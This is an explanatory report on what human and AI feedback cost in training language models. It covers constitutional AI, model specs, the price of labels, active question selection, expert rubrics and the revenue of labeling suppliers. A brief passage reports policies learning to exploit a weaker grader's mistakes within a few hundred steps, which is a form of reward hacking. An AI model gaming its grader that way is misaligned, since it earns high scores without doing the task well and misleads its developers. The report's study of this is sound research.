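Anthropic has trained its Claude models with forms of constitutional AI since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behavior it wants, while keeping some fixed rules for dangerous cases. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the document's length at more than 35,000 tokens, or about 26,000 words, which would take a person nearly two hours to read.

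Anthropic uses this constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write conversations and suitable responses and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on all of this material. AI feedback is therefore part of Anthropic's current process, but the company's description does not give the share of rankings that come from Claude. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and preference data for reinforcement learning, but "preference data" could mean choices by people, models or both.

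OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reported that the company intended the first version, published in 2024, as guidelines for researchers and human labelers. A specification can therefore direct human feedback as well as AI feedback. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that the company was training its models to follow the document's principles, although its released models did not yet fully do so.

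OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec is mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude. OpenAI deliberately leaves the details of training out of the Spec and says that different kinds of behavior often require different techniques. The Spec is therefore good evidence of the goals of training but not of how much of the grading models do. OpenAI also uses the Spec for testing, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow it.

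Writing such a document takes many people. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Spec, and many more, including engineers, lawyers and policy staff, have reviewed it. They revise it when users find unclear passages, tests reveal problems, or new products raise questions it does not cover. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules, and changed parts of the Spec in response.

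### Paying per revision

With human labels, the time people spend rises with every comparison. With an AI judge, most of it goes into writing instructions and checking that the judge applies them as intended:

**human time = number of revisions × (time to write + time to check)**

Suppose a revision takes 250 hours of human work, enough time for people to make 7,500 two-minute comparisons. If the judge makes 7,500 comparisons under that revision, the two methods take the same amount of human time, and further comparisons by the judge add none. The people who write specifications may earn more than crowdworkers. If they earn five times as much per hour, the labor costs would be equal at 37,500 comparisons, still far fewer than the 182,831 that the feedback model made for constitutional AI. The judge's computing costs extra, but much less per comparison than human labor.

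The methods differ in how far they make this change:

| Method | What people provide | What makes the human work grow |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A choice for each comparison | More comparisons |
| Constitutional AI | Principles for harm, choices for helpfulness | Revised principles, more helpfulness comparisons |
| Lee and colleagues | Judging instructions and labels to test them | New tasks |
| Rule-based rewards | Rules, grader instructions and a small labeled set | New or revised rules |
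| Rubrics written by experts | Criteria for each prompt | More prompts |

Of these AI methods, expert-written rubrics save the least human work, because experts must write a separate list of criteria for each prompt. But developers can use one rubric to grade any number of answers to that prompt, including answers from later policies, while a human comparison covers only two answers.

A written specification also makes it easier for developers to change the goal. Existing labels lose their value when the goal changes. When Anthropic decided that it no longer wanted evasive refusals, for example, its old harm comparisons rewarded the wrong behavior. If the goal is in writing, developers can edit the text and have the AI judge label the same pairs again.

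People still have to compare the grader model's answers with human ones, because each revision may have side effects and a new grader may interpret the same instruction differently. In a policy memo on constitutional AI, Anthropic says the method's benefit is that it needs a smaller amount of high-quality human supervision, but cautions that it does not replace thorough testing before release.

Better models may shorten some specifications. OpenAI's specification once advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The company does not expect better models to shorten the guidance on questions such as which content a model should refuse to provide. People disagree about the right answer, and a more capable model cannot determine which trade-off its developers ought to choose.

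## What the same money buys in human labels, AI labels and better-chosen questions

An AI label costs far less than a human one, but it may not be better value if the policy learns less from it. Google's researchers compared the two in 2023 using the same number of each, so their comparison didn't account for price. Banerjee and colleagues instead spent the same amount of money on each.

### One budget, two kinds of label

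Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a human-labeled pair at $1.30. For a synthetic pair, one model writes the conversation and both replies, and another model picks the better reply. This cost $0.0102 per pair for helpful replies and $0.0194 for summaries, so the same budget buys very different amounts:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
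| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | About 39,000 | About 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Nearly all of the price of each synthetic pair came from the judge's 32 votes on it. With one vote per pair, $1,000 would buy more than two million helpfulness pairs, but Banerjee and colleagues did not test whether those labels would train a model as well as labels based on 32 votes.

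The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred outputs in its training data, then learned from the comparisons through direct preference optimization. A separate AI judge compared the model's output with a human-preferred output for each of 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts where the judge chose the model's output.

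The models trained on synthetic pairs made most of their gains in helpfulness with the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then leveled off, and Olmo got worse. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra pairs add little new information when one small model writes them all and one judge labels them.

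The best human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset of assistant replies that annotators compared under written guidelines. Spending up to $1,000 on this data barely improved the models. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues did not test any budget for human data between $1,000 and $13,000 on this task, so human data may catch up with synthetic data for less than $13,000.

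On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama reached a win rate of 72 percent with synthetic pairs and 59 percent with $13,000 of human ones. Qwen, which could already summarize fairly well, at first got worse with human data:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

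A small dataset may have damaged a skill the model already had, before there was enough data to improve it. A developer who bought a few hundred human labels as a trial would have concluded that the labels were harmful.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between the two sources. One percent of the money buys about 12,700 synthetic pairs, and the other 99 percent buys 9,900 human pairs. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better source alone. For Llama's summaries, it did worse than either. The models trained on the mixture had almost as many human pairs as those trained only on human data, so a shortage of human labels does not explain the loss. Each source may have diluted the other.

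*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human and automatic labeling in a dataset for training reward models. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the human effort, though it covered only a couple of percent of the data. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

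### Problems with the dollar comparison

Banerjee and colleagues inferred the price of $1.30 from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, which is different work from comparing two summaries. The pattern held when they recalculated their results for prices between $1.00 and $1.60.

Actual prices vary much more than that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair. Its annotators, a trained team of fewer than 20, spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. At $0.10, 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget, and two of the three models would have done better on helpfulness with the human data. At $10, the top of Lambert's range for 2026, those pairs would cost $100,000.

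Price also doesn't fully explain the result on summaries. Qwen reached 53 percent with 12,000 human pairs and did better with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data. Since $200 to $400 buys about 10,000 to 21,000 synthetic pairs, the synthetic data seems to have helped more even at roughly equal numbers. When Google's researchers used human and AI labels for the same summaries, the resulting policies were equally good.

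This difference probably comes more from the summaries than from who compared them. The human judgments date from 2020, and models of that time wrote most of the summaries being judged. Each new model imitated the preferred outputs in its dataset before learning from any comparison. A model trained on the human data therefore learned to write summaries like those from 2020, while one trained on the synthetic data imitated a more recent system. Banerjee and colleagues compared whole datasets, so their result doesn't isolate the value of a human judgment.

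The test may also have favored the synthetic data. Its helpfulness prompts came from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Banerjee and colleagues had modeled the synthetic conversations on ones from that dataset and filtered them to similar lengths, about 180 tokens on average, while HelpSteer3's examples average 1,052. But similarity to the test can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's own human comparisons resemble the test even more closely, yet they trained weaker models than HelpSteer3 did.

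For summaries, the AI judge was instructed to favor short, cleanly formatted text and to ignore whether it sounded human. Summaries averaged 92 tokens from models trained on synthetic data and 213 from those trained on human data. The human labelers in 2020 followed different instructions and weighed accuracy and coverage, so part of the gap may reflect a change in what counts as a good summary.

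No person judged the finished models on the full test. Two of the researchers checked the AI judge on 50 comparisons for each task:

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% | 60% |
| The AI judge and one researcher | 72% | 78% |
| The AI judge and the other researcher | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each researcher about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, but an agreement rate measured on 50 comparisons can easily be off by 12 percentage points. A check this small would catch a very bad judge but could miss a moderate preference for the style of AI-written text. Such a preference would raise the scores of the models trained on synthetic data.

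As with constitutional AI, the synthetic price leaves out the earlier human work on which the models depend.

Finally, Banerjee and colleagues bought no new human judgments. Their human datasets contain outputs from other models, so the experiment doesn't show what $1,000 would achieve if people compared outputs from the model in training, which is the kind of feedback Christiano expected developers to need. The experiment supports only the narrower advice that a developer training a small model should try synthetic data before buying an existing type of human dataset at market prices.

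"Human data" also covers sources of very different quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which treats a Reddit comment as better than another if it got a higher score despite being posted later. Nobody had to pay annotators for these preferences, but every model trained on them performed worse than it had before the training. Reddit users also vote for jokes and for comments that are easy to see, and forum comments do not read like an assistant's replies.

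### Earlier prices

AI labels have been much cheaper than human ones since language models became usable as judges. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives prices from a project at the Chinese company Tencent. Paying three people to judge one pair of replies cost 6.3 yuan. Gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, labeled all nine replies to a prompt for 0.32 yuan.

Nine replies form 36 pairs, so at 6.3 yuan per pair, human labels would cost 226.8 yuan per prompt. Li and colleagues report about 150 yuan and don't explain the difference. Human labels cost about 470 times as much as AI labels by the 150-yuan figure and about 710 times as much by the 226.8-yuan figure. The ratio is large partly because three people judged each pair.

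| Task | Human price | AI price | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ranking nine replies | 150 to 227 yuan per prompt | 0.32 yuan per prompt | 470 to 710 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 per pair | $0.0102 per pair | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | $1.30 per pair | $0.0194 per pair | 67 |

Banerjee and colleagues used 32 votes per pair, and their price for synthetic data includes writing the conversations. Tencent's model compared each pair only twice, reversing the order of the replies the second time. Because of these differences, the ratios do not show that AI labels lost their advantage between 2024 and 2026.

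Tencent's cheap AI labels were nearly worthless for some kinds of question. When people checked them, the AI judge had picked the right reply in 78 percent of pairs for open questions, but in only 56 percent for mathematics and 48 percent for multiple-choice questions. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. The judge tended to pick detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were correct.

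Li and colleagues then gave the judge the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions and had it sort the replies into right and wrong before comparing them further. Accuracy rose to 80 and 82 percent, and the price per prompt rose from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. The change turned random labels into useful ones for about a tenth more money, but someone had to supply the correct answers first.

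People also evaluated the trained models on 240 prompts. Training on the basic AI labels made people prefer the model's replies to others more often, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. With the improved labels, that share rose by 2.08 points. These changes amount to 11 fewer satisfactory replies and 5 more, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size, but they show how a model can win more comparisons while giving fewer good answers.

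### Choosing which questions to ask

Before 2020, researchers hoped to reduce the cost of human feedback by asking people fewer, more informative questions. In the experiments with robots and Atari games, choosing pairs on which reward models disagreed was unreliable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings with a language model.

Their team at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. For comparison, they used the offline method, in which developers collect every label on the starting model's outputs before any training begins. Their own method updates both models after every 64 judgments:

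1. The current policy writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system picks the pair of replies whose comparison should be most informative and sends it to the judge.
3. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
4. The policy learns from the updated reward model, and the cycle starts again with new prompts.

As in the 2017 experiments, the system picks the pair on which its predictors disagree most. The predictors here are 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Suppose three of them give reply A a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of beating reply B. The judge's choice will help show which of them is closer to the truth. If all three predict 50 percent, the choice is also hard to predict, but the networks already agree that the replies are about equally good, so a label would add little information.

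In one example, the task is to decide whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The most informative pair of replies is "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A developer who chose pairs at random would sometimes pay for a judgment between two replies that mean the same thing.

Frequent updates caused the performance of earlier online methods to collapse after improving for a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal. If the reward model gives reply A a 70 percent chance of beating reply B, the usual signal is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Adding 0.05, an illustrative value, changes the signals to 0.25 and −0.15, so the policy moves toward good replies a little more strongly than away from bad ones.

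With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched the offline method trained on 200,000. At $1.30 per choice, the cost would fall from $260,000 to less than $26,000. Asghari and colleagues credit both the constant updating and the selection of informative pairs. Fresh labels therefore reduced the number of labels needed, as well as keeping the reward model up to date.

These choices came from a simulator, not from people. The simulator was a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both replies, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into probabilities and draw a choice at random. They then used the same simulator to measure how often the trained policy beat the original one, so a policy that learned the simulator's errors would have scored higher as a result.

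The simulator's mistakes also follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which the new reward model assumes, but people's mistakes often don't. Five people might give three different explanations for their choice on a pair that reveals a lot about the simulator. The tenfold saving is good evidence about the algorithm, but it doesn't yet measure how much human labor the algorithm would save.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that with a million choices, their method would match the offline method with a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. They fitted the same formula to both methods:

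**win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)**

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in n reduces a method's share of losses by the same factor. Losses fall faster for a method with a larger b, so the predicted saving grows with the number of labels. But nobody has observed the 1,000-fold saving, even with a simulated judge. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each. A billion choices is 5,000 times as many, and either curve could flatten long before that.

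The method would also be harder to run with people. It needs 64 judgments before it can continue, so collecting 20,000 would take more than 300 rounds. If each comparison took two minutes, one person would need over two hours per round. A team of 64 could finish a round in two minutes but would then have to wait for the next set. Ziegler and colleagues had already recommended collecting judgments in batches because of practical problems with continuous collection.

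### When random questions do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from choosing questions. They used direct preference optimization to train four models with up to 7 billion parameters on fresh comparisons from several AI judges, selecting the comparisons either by a measure of uncertainty or at random. Selecting by uncertainty gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

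Their result does not directly contradict the Google DeepMind experiment because the selection methods differ. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts for which the policy's replies were least predictable, then chose the pairs of replies whose implicit scores from the policy differed most. They didn't look for disagreement between several reward models. They also trained without a separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues tried and found uncompetitive.

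Selection did help in one unstable case. When Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with random comparisons collapsed, and the model's average score on tests of general ability fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With selected comparisons, the score stayed almost the same, although selection didn't improve the win rate.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared well-chosen human labels directly with a large number of AI labels. Their task was to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments, which requires a label for each comment instead of a choice between two outputs. A human label cost about 8 cents, and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. They used the labels to train small classifiers and tested these against human judgments. The scores below are for one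 of the four classifiers, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Training labels | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, chosen for uncertainty | $44 | 0.703 |
| 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.726 |
| 24,774 AI labels | $28 | 0.771 |

Three of the four classifiers did best with the large set of AI labels, and the fourth did best with the 3,800 human labels. None of the four methods for choosing comments reliably beat random selection, whether people or AI supplied the labels. An AI model had already removed comments that were not about immigration, for an extra $6.14, so the remaining ones were all fairly relevant. Choosing comments carefully might help more with an unfiltered collection.

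The AI labels also depended on good instructions. Hakimi and colleagues asked the model whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. When they asked for a single overall judgment instead, the model flagged many comments that criticized policy without attacking anyone. They had introduced the two questions to help their human annotators, who had rarely agreed in a first trial with a single question. The new wording improved both the human and the AI labels at no extra cost.

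### Asking for more than a choice

A person who compares two stories may notice weak dialogue and a predictable ending, but a label records only which story was better. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much a policy could learn from a small number of written assessments, using a larger AI model in place of the human expert.

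In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert scored an output and wrote a detailed assessment of it. A weaker grader, built from the same model as the policy, learned from these assessments and supplied the rewards during training. When the policy started to exploit the grader's mistakes, or after a fixed number of steps, the expert assessed new outputs and the grader learned from the new assessments.

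Ye and Benton first trained each policy with the expert scoring every output, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. They then calculated how much of the resulting improvement in the expert's score a cheaper method achieved. If the score rises from 40 to 80 with full supervision and from 40 to 60 with a cheaper method, the cheaper method achieves 50 percent of the improvement.

They could teach the grader by putting guidance in its prompt, such as a rubric based on the expert's assessments, or by fine-tuning it to write assessments like the expert's.

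| Policy | How the grader learned | Share of the gap recovered | Reduction in expert assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt | Up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning | 100% | 3-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 | Prompt | Up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

Prompting helped Haiku, the stronger model, less than the table suggests. Haiku recovered 39 percent of the gap when it trained against an ordinary grader that had received no expert feedback, with the expert used only to decide when to stop, and the improved prompts did no better. Qwen recovered only 8 percent under the same conditions, so the improved prompts did help it. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance on how to grade. But fine-tuning worked well for both models, and Haiku needed a smaller share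 of the expert assessments than Qwen to recover the whole gap.

The written explanations mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained Qwen's grader to predict only the expert's score, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. The policy took much longer to exploit a grader trained on the same number of full assessments. Choosing outputs where the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert produced no better prompts than choosing at random.

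A human expert would need more time to write an assessment than to give a score. If writing took ten times as long, a tenfold reduction in assessments would save no labor. The expert would also have to read the stories, which were about 1,000 words long and would take four minutes each at 250 words a minute. The rubric method used about 3,000 assessments for Qwen, which would require 200 hours of reading, not counting the writing. Full supervision used about 50 times as many, which would require 10,000 hours of reading.

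These savings matter most when each judgment is expensive. Suppose a developer could avoid buying 180,000 labels, as in the Google DeepMind experiment. At about a cent each, that would save roughly $1,800, and a slow selection method could cost more than that. At $1.30 each, it would save $234,000, and if a specialist charged $50 per judgment, it would save $9 million. Both Asghari and colleagues and Ye and Benton used AI models as their judges, so the savings have not yet been measured with human specialists, where they would be largest.

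## Where spending on human judgment went

Companies that recruit and manage people to produce data for AI developers have reported fast growth, even though much cheaper AI labels could have reduced what developers spend on human ones. More of the money now goes to specialists who write problems, answers and grading criteria, and less of the work is picking the better of two replies.

### Human data and the final training run

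Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing for the leading language models of 2024. For labeling, they added up the estimated revenue of major suppliers, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the reported costs of training top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-405B.

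The two totals cover different activities. Suppliers' revenue includes all sales to any customer for any purpose, while the computing total includes only each model's final training run and leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centers. Zhu and Kang also don't name Google's Gemini among the models, although Scale AI was annotating data for it by 2025. If the missing research and models used 2.1 times as much computing as the final runs, the two totals would be equal. Suppliers' revenue, however, leaves out what developers pay people they hire directly. The estimate is good evidence that human data had become a large expense by 2024, but weak evidence that it cost more than computing.

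Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the growth largely to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue faster than any company before it. They don't expect such rates to continue. But Mercor could have added only about $99 million, and Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Total spending could have grown 88-fold only if the other suppliers had earned almost nothing in 2023, yet OpenAI was already using Scale AI's labelers in 2019. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of growth in total spending, and may be an average of the companies' growth rates.

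Their two case studies rest on an assumed price of $100 per item:

| Project | Training items | Computing cost | Data cost at $100 each | Price at which the two would be equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model | About 140,000 | $500,000 | $14 million | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries | 600 | $360 | $60,000 | $0.60 |

Zhu and Kang point out that even at a tenth of the assumed price, data would cost more than computing. But at $1 an item, the bottom of Lambert's range for preference data, MiniMax's data would have cost $140,000, less than its computing. The $14 million is also what the data would have cost if people had labeled all of it. MiniMax does not report its labeling costs, and a developer can get many items from another model or existing collections.

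### Suppliers' revenue in 2026

Growth since 2024 has been uneven. Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of the company, and several of Meta's competitors stopped buying from it. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a Forbes projection that Scale AI's revenue would pass $1 billion in 2026. That total covers more than data, because Scale AI (2026) describes two core businesses, supplying data for AI models and building applications that use them.

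Mercor grew much faster. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that chief executive Brendan Foody, in a public post in July 2026, put annualized revenue at $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier. The Chinese news article *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a Mercor financial document, which put actual revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million. About 91 percent of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind AI assistants.

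Snorkel AI began by selling software and started supplying finished datasets in September 2025. A year later, it said its annualized revenue had risen from about $20 million to more than $350 million, according to the Reuters report *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, published by CNA. The report also mentions strong revenue growth at Surge AI but gives no amount.

| Company | Revenue | Basis |
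|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | About $870 million in 2024 | Press report |
| Scale AI | More than $1 billion in 2026, including applications | Press projection |
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Financial document described in the press |
| Mercor | $2 billion, annualized, mid-2026 | Chief executive's statement |
| Snorkel AI | More than $350 million, annualized, September 2026 | Company statement |

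Annualized revenue is usually one recent month's sales multiplied by 12. For a company growing this quickly, that figure is much higher than what customers have paid over a year. Mercor's $614 million works out to about $102 million a month, while $2 billion a year would be $167 million a month.

Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of what Mercor bills, and that the company pays them more than $4 million a day. At two thirds of revenue, they would have earned about $410 million in the first half of 2026. When Mercor announced a $750 million funding round that November, it claimed to have more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Even at $20 an hour, $4 million a day would pay for only 25,000 people working eight-hour days, or 0.5 percent of the network. Most of the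 five million therefore cannot be working regularly.

Human data may cost more than one training run and still be a small part of what a laboratory spends. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. In the same six months, all of Mercor's foundation-model customers paid the company about $560 million, or 6 percent of that amount. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of running Claude for customers, which Zhu and Kang's total leaves out, as well as the cost of training it.

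### Tasks in place of choices

With a verifiable reward, no person has to judge each output. Suppose an accountant writes a problem about the depreciation of a delivery van and works out the correct answer, $4,200. The policy can then attempt the problem many times while a program checks each final answer against that figure. The human work is in writing the problem, solving it and making sure that it has only one right answer. In programming, a person may write a task and the tests that a solution must pass. If an expert spends five hours on a task at $100 an hour, the task costs $500, or 50 cents per attempt if the policy attempts it 1,000 times.

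Developers can reuse a task to train later policies, so Christiano's worry about buying new feedback for each system applies less here. But a task is useless for training a policy that always solves it or never does, because all the attempts earn the same reward and the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another. Developers then need new tasks that the policy solves only some of the time, and fewer people can write them as the policy improves. A customer may therefore keep buying human work even though it doesn't need new comparisons to train a reward model.

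Many professional tasks have no single correct answer, so experts write rubrics that a model uses to grade responses. Suppliers also sell training environments, simulated workplaces where an AI agent can practice. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a set of invoices and a check that the agent has entered them correctly. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Thousands of agents can practice in the same copy, so building it is mostly a fixed cost, though each new task needs its own instructions and check.

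At Snorkel AI, experts devise scenarios, tasks and rubrics, and AI does much of the quality checking that people used to do. The company draws on tens of thousands of specialists in fields such as law, medicine and programming, and it charges for finished data instead of hours worked. Chief executive Alex Ratner told Reuters that he expects all useful training data to need both some human input and automated methods for the foreseeable future. His company sells both, so his forecast is not independent evidence.

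Experts also still judge outputs. According to 茄子, Mercor's lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers evaluate answers from AI models. These evaluations are human feedback just as a crowdworker's comparisons are, but the experts earn a higher hourly wage and probably spend more time on each one.

### How spending can rise as comparisons fall

When developers buy two kinds of human work, the cost formula has two main terms:

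**human cost = (comparisons × time per comparison × hourly pay) + (expert tasks × time per task × hourly pay) + fixed costs**

AI feedback reduces the number of human comparisons in the first term. It does nothing to the second, which can grow at the same time. Suppose a hypothetical developer buys a million comparisons one year. The next year it gives 90 percent of them to an AI judge and hires experts to write 20,000 tasks:

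| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons, 2 minutes each at $20 an hour | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of comparisons | $667,000 | $67,000 |
| Expert tasks, 5 hours each at $100 an hour | 0 | 20,000 |
| Cost of expert tasks | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| Hours of human work | About 33,000 | About 103,000 |
| Total cost, without fixed costs | $667,000 | $10,067,000 |

The developer collects a tenth as many human comparisons but spends 15 times as much on human work overall. The $600,000 it saves on comparisons would pay for only 1,200 of the expert tasks. Total hours triple, and the rest of the increase comes from the higher wage.

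No supplier publishes how many comparisons it sells, so the fall in comparisons is inferred from what developers and suppliers say about their methods. The rise in spending is better documented, but AI feedback may not have caused it. Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion. A company growing at that rate may buy more of everything, including human work. Without AI judges, it might have spent even more on people, or it might have trained on fewer comparisons because it could not afford more. Suppliers' revenue doesn't show which would have happened, but it does rule out the simple prediction that cheap AI labels would shrink the whole market.

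### What happened to general annotators

There are signs that demand has fallen for simple annotation, the work that AI can most easily replace. On September 30, 2026, Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the platform through which Anthropic had obtained most of the comparisons for its first assistant. Livemint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* reports that the platform once had more than 500,000 registered workers and generally paid a few cents per task. In July, The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported that Amazon had already closed two related services for labeling and human review to new customers.

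Amazon gave no detailed reason, and AI feedback is only one possible cause. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organizer, told reporters that Amazon had put few resources into the platform while workers moved to its competitors. A 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland had also found that as many as 46 percent of the platform's workers used AI models to complete tasks, so developers who paid for human judgment there could unknowingly get AI feedback.

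In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes that she joined the platform in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and that it became her full-time job. She says that the work was typically underpaid, but that single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities often had few alternatives. Higher spending on lawyers and doctors does not replace these workers' income.

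Job cuts at Scale AI are harder to interpret. In July 2025, the company dismissed about 200 employees, 14 percent of its staff, and 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive blamed changes in demand and said the company had expanded its generative AI capacity too quickly. But *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) notes that customers were reportedly leaving because of the Meta deal, and that Scale AI had left confidential training materials publicly accessible online. Foody said at the time that many of those customers were coming to Mercor, which suggests that some of the spending moved to another supplier.

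Scale AI made further cuts to its frontier data team in late 2026. The company confirmed the cuts to Business Insider, which reported that they affected dozens of people, citing an unnamed source. Scale AI said it was still investing in the business and reorganizing it to meet customers' changing needs. This is consistent with a shift toward expert work, but also with a continuing loss of customers. The reports on the two rounds of cuts do not give the number of affected people who had compared outputs, so the cuts are poor evidence that AI judges replaced annotators.

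### The labor behind pretraining text

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, reach much larger sums than Zhu and Kang because they price a different kind of work, writing the text used to pretrain language models. Developers took most of this text from the internet and paid almost nothing for it, so the sums estimate what it would have cost to pay the writers, not what anyone spent.

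Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. They assume that people write 30 words a minute, with practically no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. An hour of work then produces 1,800 words, and the cost is

**$3.85 / 1,800 words = about $0.0021 per word**

At this rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and a trillion words about $2.1 billion. The 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing.

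Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The cost of the text exceeded 10 percent of annual revenue for eight of the ten model-training organizations they examined, and exceeded total annual revenue for three.

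They conclude that paying the people who produce training data *should* be the largest expense in building a language model. Their argument is partly about fairness. Models depend on this writing and can compete with the people who wrote it, yet licensing deals mainly benefit large publishers and platforms, and most authors receive nothing. They acknowledge that paying even these low wages would make current models too expensive for all but the richest companies, so they call for research on training with less text, collecting it with consent, and identifying and paying authors.

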